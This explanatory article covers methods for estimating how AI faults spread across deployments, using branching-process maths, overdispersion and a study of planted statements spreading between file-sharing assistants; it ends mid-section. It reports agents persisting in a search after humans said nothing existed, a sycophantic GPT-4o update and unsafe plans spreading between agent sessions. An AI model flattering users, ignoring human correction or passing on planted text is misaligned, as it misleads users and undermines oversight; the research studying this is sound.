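# Estimating how far AI-caused harms spread across deployments

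## What is being estimated, and how one fault reaches many deployments

One artificial intelligence (AI) model can run in thousands or millions of places at once, including behind a bank's help desk, in a programmer's editor and in a chat window on a phone. When the model or something around it goes wrong, the damage may stay where it began or spread to many other places. Estimating the spread means estimating how many places a fault will affect, how likely that is and how much damage it will do. Researchers take most of their methods from older fields with similar problems, such as epidemiology, reliability engineering and insurance.

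The unit of counting is the deployment, which is one running use of an AI model by one user, organisation or agent session. (An agent is a model that acts in steps, using software tools and reacting to the results.) The seed is the first deployment to fail, and its failure does not come from another deployment. Cascade size is the number of deployments affected from one seed, including the seed, so a fault that doesn't spread has a cascade size of 1. Reach is the affected share of all exposed deployments. If 40 of 1,000 exposed deployments are affected, the cascade size is 40 and the reach is 4%. Severity is the amount of harm in an affected deployment, measured in units such as dollars or hours of outage. It varies separately from reach, since a fault can affect every user but do almost no harm to each, or ruin one firm without spreading to others.

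### Three routes

In contagion, one affected deployment affects another. A harmless case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe how four agents were organising an event there in mid-2025 when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The seed was o3, the cascade size was four, and the reach among the agents on that task was 100%. Because the agents ran on different companies'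 models, a flaw in one shared model cannot explain the episode.

A common cause is a fault in something shared, such as a model, an update or a supplier, that makes many deployments fail without passing from one to another. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. The rollback began on 28 April and took about a day. Because the update affected each deployment directly, it makes little sense to look for a seed, meaning a first case that spread to the others, and the count has to start from the faulty component.

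Faults usually spread more slowly when one model inherits them from another. Developers build new models out of old ones, by training an existing model further or by training on text that a model produced, and the new model can inherit the old one's faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The cause was the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the scoring favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". During training, however, the habit also grew in answers given without the personality, and some of the outputs with creatures in them ended up among the training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had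 found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

False statements spread in the same way. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, point out that Anthropic inadvertently trained the first version of Claude 4 on hallucinated text from Claude 3, which the new model then repeated. They also mapped the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies on other models, datasets and websites, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. But a model can depend on a faulty source without inheriting the fault, and many faulty models have no descendants. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 openly available models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Only 136 of them had fine-tuned descendants, 419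 in all. One flagged model had 24, only some of which carried the flaw.

The routes can combine. An inherited fault becomes a common cause for every deployment of the new model, and any of those deployments may then pass its errors to others. A shared model can also make contagion easier because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct faulty inputs from one another.

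### Mean, median, quantile and independence

Suppose five faults had cascade sizes of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 92. The mean is the sum divided by the number of faults, 100/5 = 20, though none of the five had a size near 20. The median is the middle value in order, which is 2. A quantile extends the median to other positions in the order. The 80% quantile is the smallest value that at least 80% of the faults do not exceed, which is 4 here. If the largest fault had hit 992 deployments instead of 92, the mean would be 200 and the median would still be 2.

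Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of the two probabilities. If two deployments are independent and each fails with probability 1%, both fail with probability 0.01%, or one in 10,000. For deployments that are not independent, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, applies a result by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. When the probabilities are small, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two. Here the upper limit is 1%, a hundred times the figure for independent deployments.

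### From failure to expected loss

Expected loss is the mean loss over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Analysts usually split it into factors. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the mean severity of that harm. Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of months, human checks prevent half of those failures from causing harm, and a harmful failure costs $500 on average. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 a month. Srivastava and Sah focus mostly on P(H | F, A), because a company can lower it with an approval step or a faster off switch, without changing the model.

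Their formula assumes that harm never occurs without a failure and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava later relaxed both assumptions. *R-BED* makes every factor conditional on the system as configured, and it accounts separately for misuse and for harm from a system that works as intended.

It is also easy to misuse the formula by treating an actual loss as the expected loss and solving for the probability of failure. An expected loss also averages over the releases that go well, so a single disaster is compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah treat that sum as the expected loss and wrongly infer that the release had about a 98% chance of failing.

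A variant adds a factor for extent. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the fraction lost in a default, times the amount outstanding. By analogy, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

Blast radius is how much an action can affect, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars. Cascade size is the corresponding measure for a fault that spreads between deployments.

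The chain of probabilities in *R-BED* is exact because each factor is conditional on the events before it. A product of separately measured averages is guaranteed to equal the mean loss only if the factors are independent or, when there are just two, uncorrelated. Suppose half of all harmful faults affect 10 deployments and half affect 90, for a mean of 50, and the harm per deployment is $10 in half of the faults and $90 in the other half, for a mean of $50. The product of the means is $2,500. If size and severity are independent, losses of $100, $900, $900 and $8,100 are equally likely, and the mean loss is also $2,500. But if the faults that affect more deployments also do more harm in each, only the $100 and $8,100 losses occur, and the mean is $4,100. If they do less harm in each, every loss is $900.

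When the factors behind a loss worsen together, which in finance is called wrong-way risk, multiplying their averages underestimates the expected loss. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single attack makes harmful actions more likely, hinders recovery and widens the blast radius at the same time. The expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages, and the 99.9% quantile of the loss is 210 times the expected loss. They chose the inputs for illustration, so these multiples are no guide to any real system, but the direction of the error follows from the arithmetic.

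### Many steps, many deployments

Agents work through long tasks, and each step is a new chance to fail. If every one of T steps has the same probability h of a harmful failure (the hazard) and the steps are independent, all of them go well with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard of 1% per step, the cumulative probability is 9.6% after 10 steps and 18.2% after 20. It passes 50% at 69 steps, a figure *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses to illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

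Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but incorrectly write that doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small. If p is the probability for T steps, the probability for 2T steps is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is never more than 2p. Growth is close to linear while p is small, then slows. For example, going from 69 steps to 138 raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

The weaker part of the formula is the assumption that steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the gap may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. Clustering of this kind, whatever its cause, means that fewer runs contain any failure than the formula predicts for the same average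 hazard, and that the runs with failures contain more of them.

The running example is 1,000 deployments of one assistant, each with a 1% chance of a harmful failure in any given month. The mean number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a month, whether or not the failures are independent, because means always add. Srivastava writes that "dependence matters for everything beyond the mean." These figures fit a fleet with about ten failures in a typical month, but they also fit one that has no failures in 99 months out of 100 and in which all 1,000 deployments fail in the remaining month.

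Thorough testing of one deployment can establish the 1% but cannot distinguish these two fleets. Much recent work on evaluation starts from this gap. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warned that minor defects in a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build products on) can carry over into the many settings where it runs, so safety failures may be correlated. Nagaraj and Lee describe the contrast in terms of diversification. If each agent has its own model, a fault stays local and averages out as the fleet grows, but a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once. Reid and colleagues add that when agents interact, some failures belong to no single agent, so they want organisations to govern the system as a whole.

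Neumann and Singh (2026) similarly argue, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, that most audits examine either the foundation model or the finished application and miss effects that build up between components. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a third drafts an intervention, and a passing complaint ends in a formal report. The paper sets out a research agenda but does not test a method. The GPT-4o update offers some real-world support. According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

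Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to mean a chain of effects inside one system, which is narrower than spread from one deployment to another. Tracing such a chain can explain why a chatbot escalated a complaint. Estimating the size of a cascade across deployments also requires other data, above all how many further deployments a failing one affects and how often deployments fail at the same time.

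## Branching models: from one failure to a distribution of cascade sizes

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further deployments that one affected deployment directly affects. A branching process is the simplest model that turns this number into a probability for every cascade size. Epidemiologists use such models for the early days of an outbreak and engineers use them for blackouts, but the basic version began with a question about surnames. In *Extinction of Families*, Watson and Galton imagined a nation in which every man starts with a different surname. In each generation, a fixed percentage of men have no son who reaches adulthood, a fixed percentage have one, and so on. Watson and Galton asked what share of the surnames would be gone after a given number of generations. The same arithmetic works for failures, with deployments in place of men and the deployments each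 one directly affects in place of sons.

### From the seed to extinction

In this model, called the Galton–Watson process, the seed is generation 0. It directly affects a random number of other deployments, called its offspring, which form generation 1. Each of these has a random number of offspring, drawn independently from the same distribution, and so on. The cascade ends at the first empty generation, which is called extinction. Its size is the total number of deployments in all generations.

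R gives only the average number of offspring, so the model also needs a probability distribution with that average. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k offspring is e^(−R) R^k / k!. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) justifies this choice for power grids. If one failure has the same small, independent chance p of bringing down each of n other components, and n is large, the number it brings down is approximately Poisson with mean R = np. At R = 0.9, 41% of affected deployments have no offspring, 37% have one, 16% have two and 6% have three or more.

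Because R is the product np, many unlikely links can matter as much as a few likely ones. A deployment with a 0.1% chance of affecting each of 900 others has an R of 0.9, and so does a deployment with a 30% chance of affecting each of three. Engineers who look only for likely links will miss the first kind of deployment.

The mean cascade size follows from a short argument. Call it m. The seed counts as 1, and each of its offspring starts a cascade of its own, also with mean m. There are R offspring on average, so m = 1 + Rm, and therefore

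m = 1 / (1 − R), for R below 1

The mean cascade size is 2 deployments at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Adding the mean sizes of successive generations (1, R, R² and so on) gives the same result, but the sum approaches its limit slowly when R is close to 1. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) gives the mean total over the first g generations as (1 − R^g)/(1 − R). Over ten generations, this is 6.5 deployments at R = 0.9 and 9.6 at R = 0.99. A trial that stopped there would hardly distinguish two faults whose final means differ by a factor of ten.

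### The Borel distribution

Most cascades are much smaller than the mean. With Poisson offspring, the cascade size C follows the Borel distribution:

P(C = n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

This follows from counting offspring. Every deployment in a cascade except the seed is the offspring of exactly one other, so the n deployments in a cascade of size n have n − 1 offspring between them. The sum of n independent Poisson numbers with mean R is itself Poisson with mean Rn, so it equals n − 1 with probability e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / (n − 1)!. But some sequences of offspring numbers with this sum cannot come from a cascade. For instance, if the seed has no offspring, there is no second deployment that could have one. Miller proves that the possible sequences make up exactly 1/n of this probability, and dividing by n turns (n − 1)! into n!.

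At R = 0.9, the formula gives a 40.7% probability that a cascade reaches one deployment and 14.9% that it reaches exactly two. These add up to more than half, so the median is 2, while the mean is 10. About 83% of cascades are no larger than the mean. At R = 0.99, the first two probabilities are 37.2% and 13.7%, which add up to 50.8%, so the median is still 2, but the mean is 100. The other figures below also come from the formula, for an unlimited population.

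| R | Mean size | Median size | Standard deviation | Chance of 100 or more | Share of all affected deployments that are in cascades of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 1.7% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 995 | 7.1% | 93% |

A typical cascade therefore gives little information about R. Someone who watched a handful of faults at R = 0.99 would probably see most of them stop after a few deployments, even though the one in fourteen cascades that reach 100 deployments cause more than nine tenths of the damage.

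The model so far starts from a single seed, but in a working fleet seeds keep arriving. If their number in a month is Poisson with mean θ, Dobson and colleagues give the mean total number of failures as θ/(1 − R). The fleet of 1,000 deployments discussed earlier averages ten failures a month. If we ignore the limit of 1,000, that average could come from an average of ten seeds a month that never spread, or from an average of one seed a month with R = 0.9. Months without failures practically never occur in the first case but make up 37% of months in the second. The standard deviation of the monthly total rises from about 3 to about 32. Contagion can therefore create the same uncertainty as a shared fault.

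The formula also lets us compare prevention with containment. Halving the number of seeds halves the expected total, and so does lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8. Dobson and colleagues recommend keeping R below 1 by some margin, in addition to the usual work to prevent first failures. They concede that in a power grid this means carrying less electricity, which costs money every day, while the blackouts it prevents are rare.

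### At the critical point

R = 1 is the critical point. To see what happens near it, replace n! in the Borel formula with Stirling's approximation, √(2πn) (n/e)^n. For large n this gives

P(C = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/c) / (R√(2π)), where c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R) ≈ 2/(1 − R)²

The first factor, n^(−3/2), falls slowly as n grows. The second, an exponential, has little effect on sizes far below c but makes sizes far above c very rare, so c acts as a cutoff. It is about 200 deployments at R = 0.9 and about 20,000 at R = 0.99. When R gets ten times closer to 1, the mean grows tenfold and the cutoff grows a hundredfold.

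At R = 1 there is no cutoff. The probability of a cascade larger than n is about 0.8/√n, which is 8% for 100 deployments and 0.8% for 10,000. In the heavy-tail notation P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α), the tail exponent α is 1/2. (The 3/2 in the formula above is the exponent for the probability of one exact size.) Every cascade still dies out, but the mean size is infinite.

The power of −3/2 does not depend on the Poisson assumption. Otter (1949), in *The Multiplicative Process*, derived how the size distribution behaves for large n, which implies that any offspring distribution with a mean of 1 gives the same power under mild conditions. Dobson and colleagues therefore suggest that −3/2 is a signature of this type of cascading failure. They find it roughly consistent with 15 years of North American blackout data, whose exponent they put between −2 and −1. That range is wide, and a different mechanism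 may explain the data. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes the heavy tail to the sizes of the cities that lose power, and objects that critical branching models leave out the physics of electricity. A heavy tail in the sizes of AI incidents would likewise be weak evidence that R is close to 1.

At R = 1, larger cascades account for more of the total risk than smaller ones, even if a cascade's cost is only proportional to its size. Dobson and colleagues calculate the risk from each size n by multiplying its probability by its cost. With proportional costs, the result falls only as n^(−1/2), so large cascades contribute substantially to the risk. Dobson and colleagues add that large cascades outweigh small ones if the cost grows faster than n^(3/2), but that threshold applies to comparisons between individual sizes. There are ten times as many sizes between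 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, so when the risk is added up over such ranges, each range contributes about three times as much as the one before it, even with proportional costs.

### Take-off

When R is above 1, a cascade in an unlimited population may never end. Let s be the probability of this, the take-off probability. Each offspring of the seed starts an unending cascade with probability s, so the number of offspring that do so is Poisson with mean Rs. The whole cascade dies out only if that number is zero, which has probability e^(−Rs). Hence

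s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

Zero always solves this equation, but when R is above 1 there is also a positive solution, which is the take-off probability. It is about 18% at R = 1.1, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2. Miller calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable once R is above 1. At R = 1.5, 22% of seeds have no offspring, 31% of cascades are over by the second generation, 36% are over by the third, and 42% eventually end.

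*T. E. Harris and Branching Processes* (2011) points out that Watson and Galton had the correct equation for the extinction of surnames but overlooked its root below one. In one of their examples, where men have 1.25 sons on average, they calculated that 23.7% of surnames are extinct after one generation and 53.3% after ten, with the increases getting smaller each generation. They still concluded that every surname eventually disappears, because a lost name never returns and each generation brings another chance of loss. But a name that has survived for many generations usually has many bearers, so its chance of loss shrinks quickly, and the share of extinct surnames levels off at about 55%.

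When there are several seeds, the spread stops only if all of their cascades die out. If each cascade dies out with probability q, then k independent cascades all die out with probability q^k. At R = 1.5, starting with three seeds instead of one raises the chance of take-off from 58% to 93%.

In practice, a cascade that takes off grows until too few unaffected deployments remain to sustain it. If each deployment can be affected only once and all are equally exposed, the reach r of such a cascade satisfies r = 1 − e^(−Rr). This is the same equation as for s, so at R = 1.5 the reach is also about 58%. In a fleet of 1,000, one seed then has a 58% chance of affecting around 580 deployments and a 42% chance of starting a small cascade, which affects fewer than three on average. The mean size is about 340, which almost never occurs. Miller simulated half a million outbreaks for each of several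 settings, in populations of 100 and 1,000, and found the same split between small and large outbreaks at R = 2. Small outbreaks had the same sizes in both populations, while large ones reached a share of the population that depended on R. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) likewise describes size distributions that have two peaks above the critical point and follow a power law at that point.

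### Several model families

An agent built on one company's model may pass on or accept a fault more readily than an agent built on another's, but a single R treats all deployments as alike. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, adapts the standard epidemic method for mixed populations to study how an unsafe course of action could spread from one AI agent session to many.

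In this model, a session can be susceptible, exposed, affected or recovered. At each decision, a session has a small probability of failing spontaneously, and this risk accumulates over many decisions. An affected session then passes text or files to other sessions, which may adopt the fault. If three sessions each have a 30% chance of adopting it, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. The affected session stops spreading the fault when it corrects itself or when someone isolates or resets it.

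If all sessions are alike, R = dq, where d is the average number of handoffs a session makes while affected and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the fault. The longer a session stays affected, the larger d is, since d equals the handoff rate, λ, divided by the recovery rate, γ. With d = 3 and q = 30%, R is 0.9 and the mean cascade size is 10. If sessions recover twice as fast, R falls to 0.45 and the mean size to 1.8.

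Some of the earlier results change if handoffs and recoveries both occur at constant random rates. Some sessions then happen to stay affected for longer and spread the fault to more recipients, so the offspring numbers vary more than Poisson numbers. The mean size is still 1/(1 − R), but the extinction probability, which Miller gives as γ divided by the transmission rate, is 1/R. The chance of take-off at R = 1.5 therefore falls from 58% to 33%, and the median size at R = 0.9 falls from 2 to 1.

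For different model families, Wu and colleagues replace R with a table of numbers, the next-generation matrix K. Each entry is the average number of sessions of one family that a single affected session of another (or the same) family directly affects. It equals (λ/γ) × q for that pair, with q averaged over the kinds of material that sessions pass on. *Structure of epidemic models* defines the entries for human diseases in the same way, with groups of people instead of model families. Here is an invented example with two families, A and B:

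| | from one A session | from one B session |
|---|---|---|
| to A sessions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| to B sessions | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An affected A session affects 1.1 others on average, 0.5 of its own family and 0.6 of the other, while an affected B session affects 0.7 in total. Multiplying the current numbers of A and B sessions by the matrix gives the mean numbers in the next generation. Starting from one A session, the mean generation sizes are 1, 1.1, 0.97, 0.875 and 0.787. Starting from one B session, they are 1, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.583. In both cases the mix soon approaches equal numbers of A and B, and from then on each generation is about 0.9 times as large as the last.

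This long-run factor is the largest eigenvalue of K, and it now serves as R. An eigenvalue is a number x for which multiplying some mix of sessions by K gives the same mix multiplied by x. For this matrix the eigenvalues solve (0.5 − x)(0.3 − x) − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so they are 0.9 and −0.1, and R = 0.9. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains geometrically why the threshold is at R = 1. Because R is below 1 here, cascades die out, even though an A session affects more than one other session on average.

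The expected cascade size is the matrix version of 1/(1 − R):

E[C] = 1ᵀ (I − K)⁻¹ v

Here v lists the seeds by family, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and 1ᵀ is a row of ones that sums over the families. The inverse (I − K)⁻¹ is the sum I + K + K² + …, with one term for each generation. In the example, a seed in family A leads on average to 6.4 affected A sessions, including itself, and 5.5 affected B sessions, or 11.8 in total. A seed in family B leads to 3.6 A sessions and 4.5 B sessions, or 8.2 in total. Mistaking the rows of K for the sources would still give R = 0.9, but an expected size of 10 for both seeds.

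Most of the risk in this example comes from transmission between the families, which a test of each family on its own would miss. Without that transmission, only the diagonal entries of the matrix would be left. R would be 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and the expected cascade sizes would be 2 and 1.4.

No one has yet filled in such a matrix for a real system. Wu and colleagues tested how models behaved when they took over a task with an unsafe plan already under way, and the results give a rough idea of q for a single handoff. They say that estimating contact rates, recovery rates, K and R would require experiments on whole groups of agents with detailed logging.

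### Where the model breaks

Wu and colleagues list several factors that can shift the threshold, including limited capacity, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and policy checks. Shared causes undermine the assumption that deployments fail and spread faults independently. The other factors concern which deployments can still be affected and how long R stays constant.

The branching formula assumes an unlimited population, so it is of little use for a group as small as the four agents that searched for the nonexistent contact list in the AI Village. In larger populations, the formula is least accurate near the critical point. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, studied outbreaks in which no one can catch the disease twice. Once n of the N individuals have had it, a contact is less likely to reach someone new, and a reproduction number of 1 falls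 to 1 − n/N. At R = 1, the largest outbreaks therefore grow only as N^(2/3) and the mean size as N^(1/3). Simulations with up to a billion individuals confirmed the second result. For 1,000 deployments, this means a mean of the order of 10 and a maximum of the order of 100, whereas the branching formula gives an infinite mean. These results hold for R between roughly 0.9 and 1.1 when N is 1,000, so in a fleet of that size, the difference between the formula's means of 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99 largely disappears.

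The branching model also starts to become inaccurate when there are too many initial cases. Near R = 1, according to *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models* (2007), this happens at about N^(1/3) initial cases if recovery brings immunity and about N^(1/2) if it doesn't, where N is the population size. For 1,000 deployments, these limits are around 10 and 32, so a faulty update that hits hundreds of deployments at once far exceeds both.

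Dobson and colleagues accounted for the system's finite size by adding a rule to the branching model that everything fails once the cascade passes a certain limit. They compared this version with a more detailed model of 1,000 components, in which each failure adds load to all the others. At R = 2, the probability that everything fails was about 80% in both models. At R = 1, it was 2.5% in the branching model and 0.3% in the detailed one. So a branching model's estimate of the worst case can be off by a factor of eight even when it closely matches the detailed model on small and medium cascades.

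Repeated contacts make R = dq too high, because d counts handoffs rather than distinct recipients. Suppose an affected agent makes ten handoffs and each has a 30% chance of passing on the fault. The formula gives R = 3. But if the agent contacts only two colleagues, five times each, it affects 2 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 1.7 of them on average, assuming the contacts are independent. One of the two may also be the colleague the fault came from, which would leave fewer agents to newly affect. Similarly, different affected agents may pass the fault to the same recipient. In Miller's simulations, the branching formula was visibly off by the third generation in a population of 100, because some individuals received the infection more than once.

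Wu and colleagues assume that AI sessions, unlike people who have recovered from measles, gain no lasting immunity, since a reset session can take in the same faulty text again. This makes little difference early in a cascade, when almost every contact is new, but later it can greatly change the outcome. At R = 1.5, with constant rates and no immunity, a cascade that takes off in a large population persists instead of burning out after reaching 58%. The share affected at any one time settles around 1 − 1/R, or a third, and given enough time nearly every deployment is affected at least once. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky note that outbreaks without immunity are also larger at the critical point, where their mean size grows as N^(1/2). Estimates that allow repeat episodes therefore need to state whether they count every episode, as a branching process does, or each deployment once, as cascade size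 does.

Finally, R can change during a cascade. Watson and Galton assumed the same offspring percentages in every generation and admitted that accurate statistics would probably show otherwise. In a power grid, R may rise as the remaining lines take on more load. In an outbreak or a software incident, it usually falls once people notice and respond, and the timing of the response can matter more than the initial value of R. Suppose R is 1.5 until someone intervenes and 0.5 from then on. The expected cascade size is 11.5 if the change comes after the third generation has appeared, and 28.4 if it comes two generations later.

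## Measured transmission between AI agents, and why a few do most of the spreading

Two faults with the same R can spread very differently. If every affected deployment passes the fault to one or two others, it spreads steadily. If most deployments pass it to no one and a few pass it to dozens, the fault usually dies out at once but occasionally grows very fast. Epidemiologists call this unequal spread overdispersion. The most detailed experiment so far on spread between AI agents found overdispersion in most of the models tested.

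### Overdispersion

Epidemiologists tended to rely on averages such as R until Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, used outbreak data to show how much individual differences matter. Their model has two steps. Each case first gets its own expected number of recipients, ν, from a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers) with mean R. The number of people it actually infects is then Poisson with mean ν. Together, the two steps give a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

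R + R²/k

The term R is the Poisson variation that exists even among identical cases, while R²/k comes from differences between cases, so a small k means very unequal spreading. According to *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data*, k = 1 gives a geometric distribution and a very large k gives a Poisson distribution. The constant random recovery rates discussed earlier also correspond to k = 1.

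A case infects no one with probability (1 + R/k)^(−k). The take-off probability s follows from the same argument as for Poisson offspring and solves s = 1 − (1 + Rs/k)^(−k). At R = 1.5 the formulas give:

| k | Variance | Cases that infect no one | Transmissions caused by the most prolific 20% | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (Poisson) | 1.5 | 22% | 45% | 58% |
| 1 | 3.75 | 40% | 62% | 33% |
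| 0.5 | 6 | 50% | 72% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 76% | 97% | 7% |

As k falls, fewer cascades take off, but those that do grow larger. The mean size of generation g is R^g for any k, so if only 7% of cascades survive, each must be much larger on average than if 58% survive. After many generations, a surviving cascade is on average almost nine times as large at k = 0.1 as with Poisson offspring, as long as plenty of agents remain uninfected.

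When R is below 1, k does not affect the mean cascade size. At R = 0.9 the mean is 10 for every k, but going from Poisson offspring to k = 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 30 to 95. At k = 0.1, 79% of cascades stop at the seed. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can therefore occur even when R is below 1.

*Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* quotes estimates of k of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at around 0.1 for COVID-19, with roughly 10% of cases causing 80% of transmission. Such estimates depend heavily on how investigators treat the last cases in a chain, who may have infected no one or may be where the tracing stopped. In *An open-access database of infectious disease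 transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving those cases out made k about ten times higher. Experiments on AI agents have the same problem because every run has to end.

### Chains of assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how unwanted text spreads between personal assistants whose users exchange files. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, so the text could only spread through a file that one assistant wrote and another later read. The researchers built 36 settings, half from workplaces (customer support, software engineering and healthcare operations) and half from private life (households, social gatherings and personal planning). Each setting had 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps.

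Every run began with one file that contained an unwanted statement, sometimes as harmless as a claim that the user prefers Coca-Cola. An assistant counted as affected once its memory held the statement. The text was meant to spread, so the results don't measure how often accidental errors spread.

The study measures depth in hops. An assistant that picks up the statement from the original file is at hop 1, one that picks it up from a file written by the first assistant is at hop 2, and so on. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four models:

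| Model | Mean reach | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Continuation per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The hop percentages understate how far the statement could have travelled, because many runs ended while it was still spreading. The study treated a chain as cut off, or right-censored, if it had reached its deepest hop within the last three time steps or if no unaffected assistants were left. Three steps covered 90% of the observed delays between hops. It counted all other chains as having stopped.

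The researchers then applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for survival data:

S(h) = S(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_(h−1)/n_(h−1))

S(h) is the probability that a chain reaches hop h, n_j is the number of runs that reached at least hop j, and d_j is the number that stopped there with time remaining. The probability of continuing at each hop was also estimated as a constant, by dividing the number of onward hops by the sum of onward hops and stopped chains.

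Suppose 100 chains reach hop 4. Forty go on to hop 5, ten stop, and the run ends before the other fifty do either. The uncorrected continuation rate is 40%, the Kaplan–Meier factor is 1 − 10/100 = 90%, and the continuation estimate is 40/(40 + 10) = 80%. The Kaplan–Meier factor is higher because it keeps the fifty unfinished chains in the denominator, which treats them as if they had continued. The continuation estimate leaves them out and is the safer of the two.

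The correction matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 chains were cut off because the run ended or no unaffected assistants were left. After correction, 85% of its chains and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B's were still going at hop 7. Most of Luna's chains ended before the run did, with half of the surviving chains ending every two hops.

The three-step rule may also classify some slow chains as dead too early. In one of the longer runs described below, a line of transmission stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. Using a window of two or four steps instead changed the continuation estimates by at most 0.04, but those windows are also too short to span a 23-step pause.

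Continuation per hop is the probability that the deepest chain in a run gets one hop deeper, which is different from R. Several assistants may have had the chance to extend that chain, so Luna's continuation of 0.71 is compatible with an R above 1.

In the main runs, outside help was used to keep the text intact from one assistant to the next. A test on the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash removed that help, and 38% of runs reached hop 1, 30% reached hop 2 and 12% reached hop 3. These figures use a stricter definition, which counts an assistant as affected only if it also retains what it needs to pass the statement on. The continuation estimate was 0.73, so even unaided chains often continued once started.

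The researchers found that statements that would weaken security or falsify records spread less than mostly harmless ones. Mean reach fell from 38% to 27% for Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If this holds elsewhere, multiplying mean reach by mean severity would overestimate the expected harm.

### Encounter and adoption

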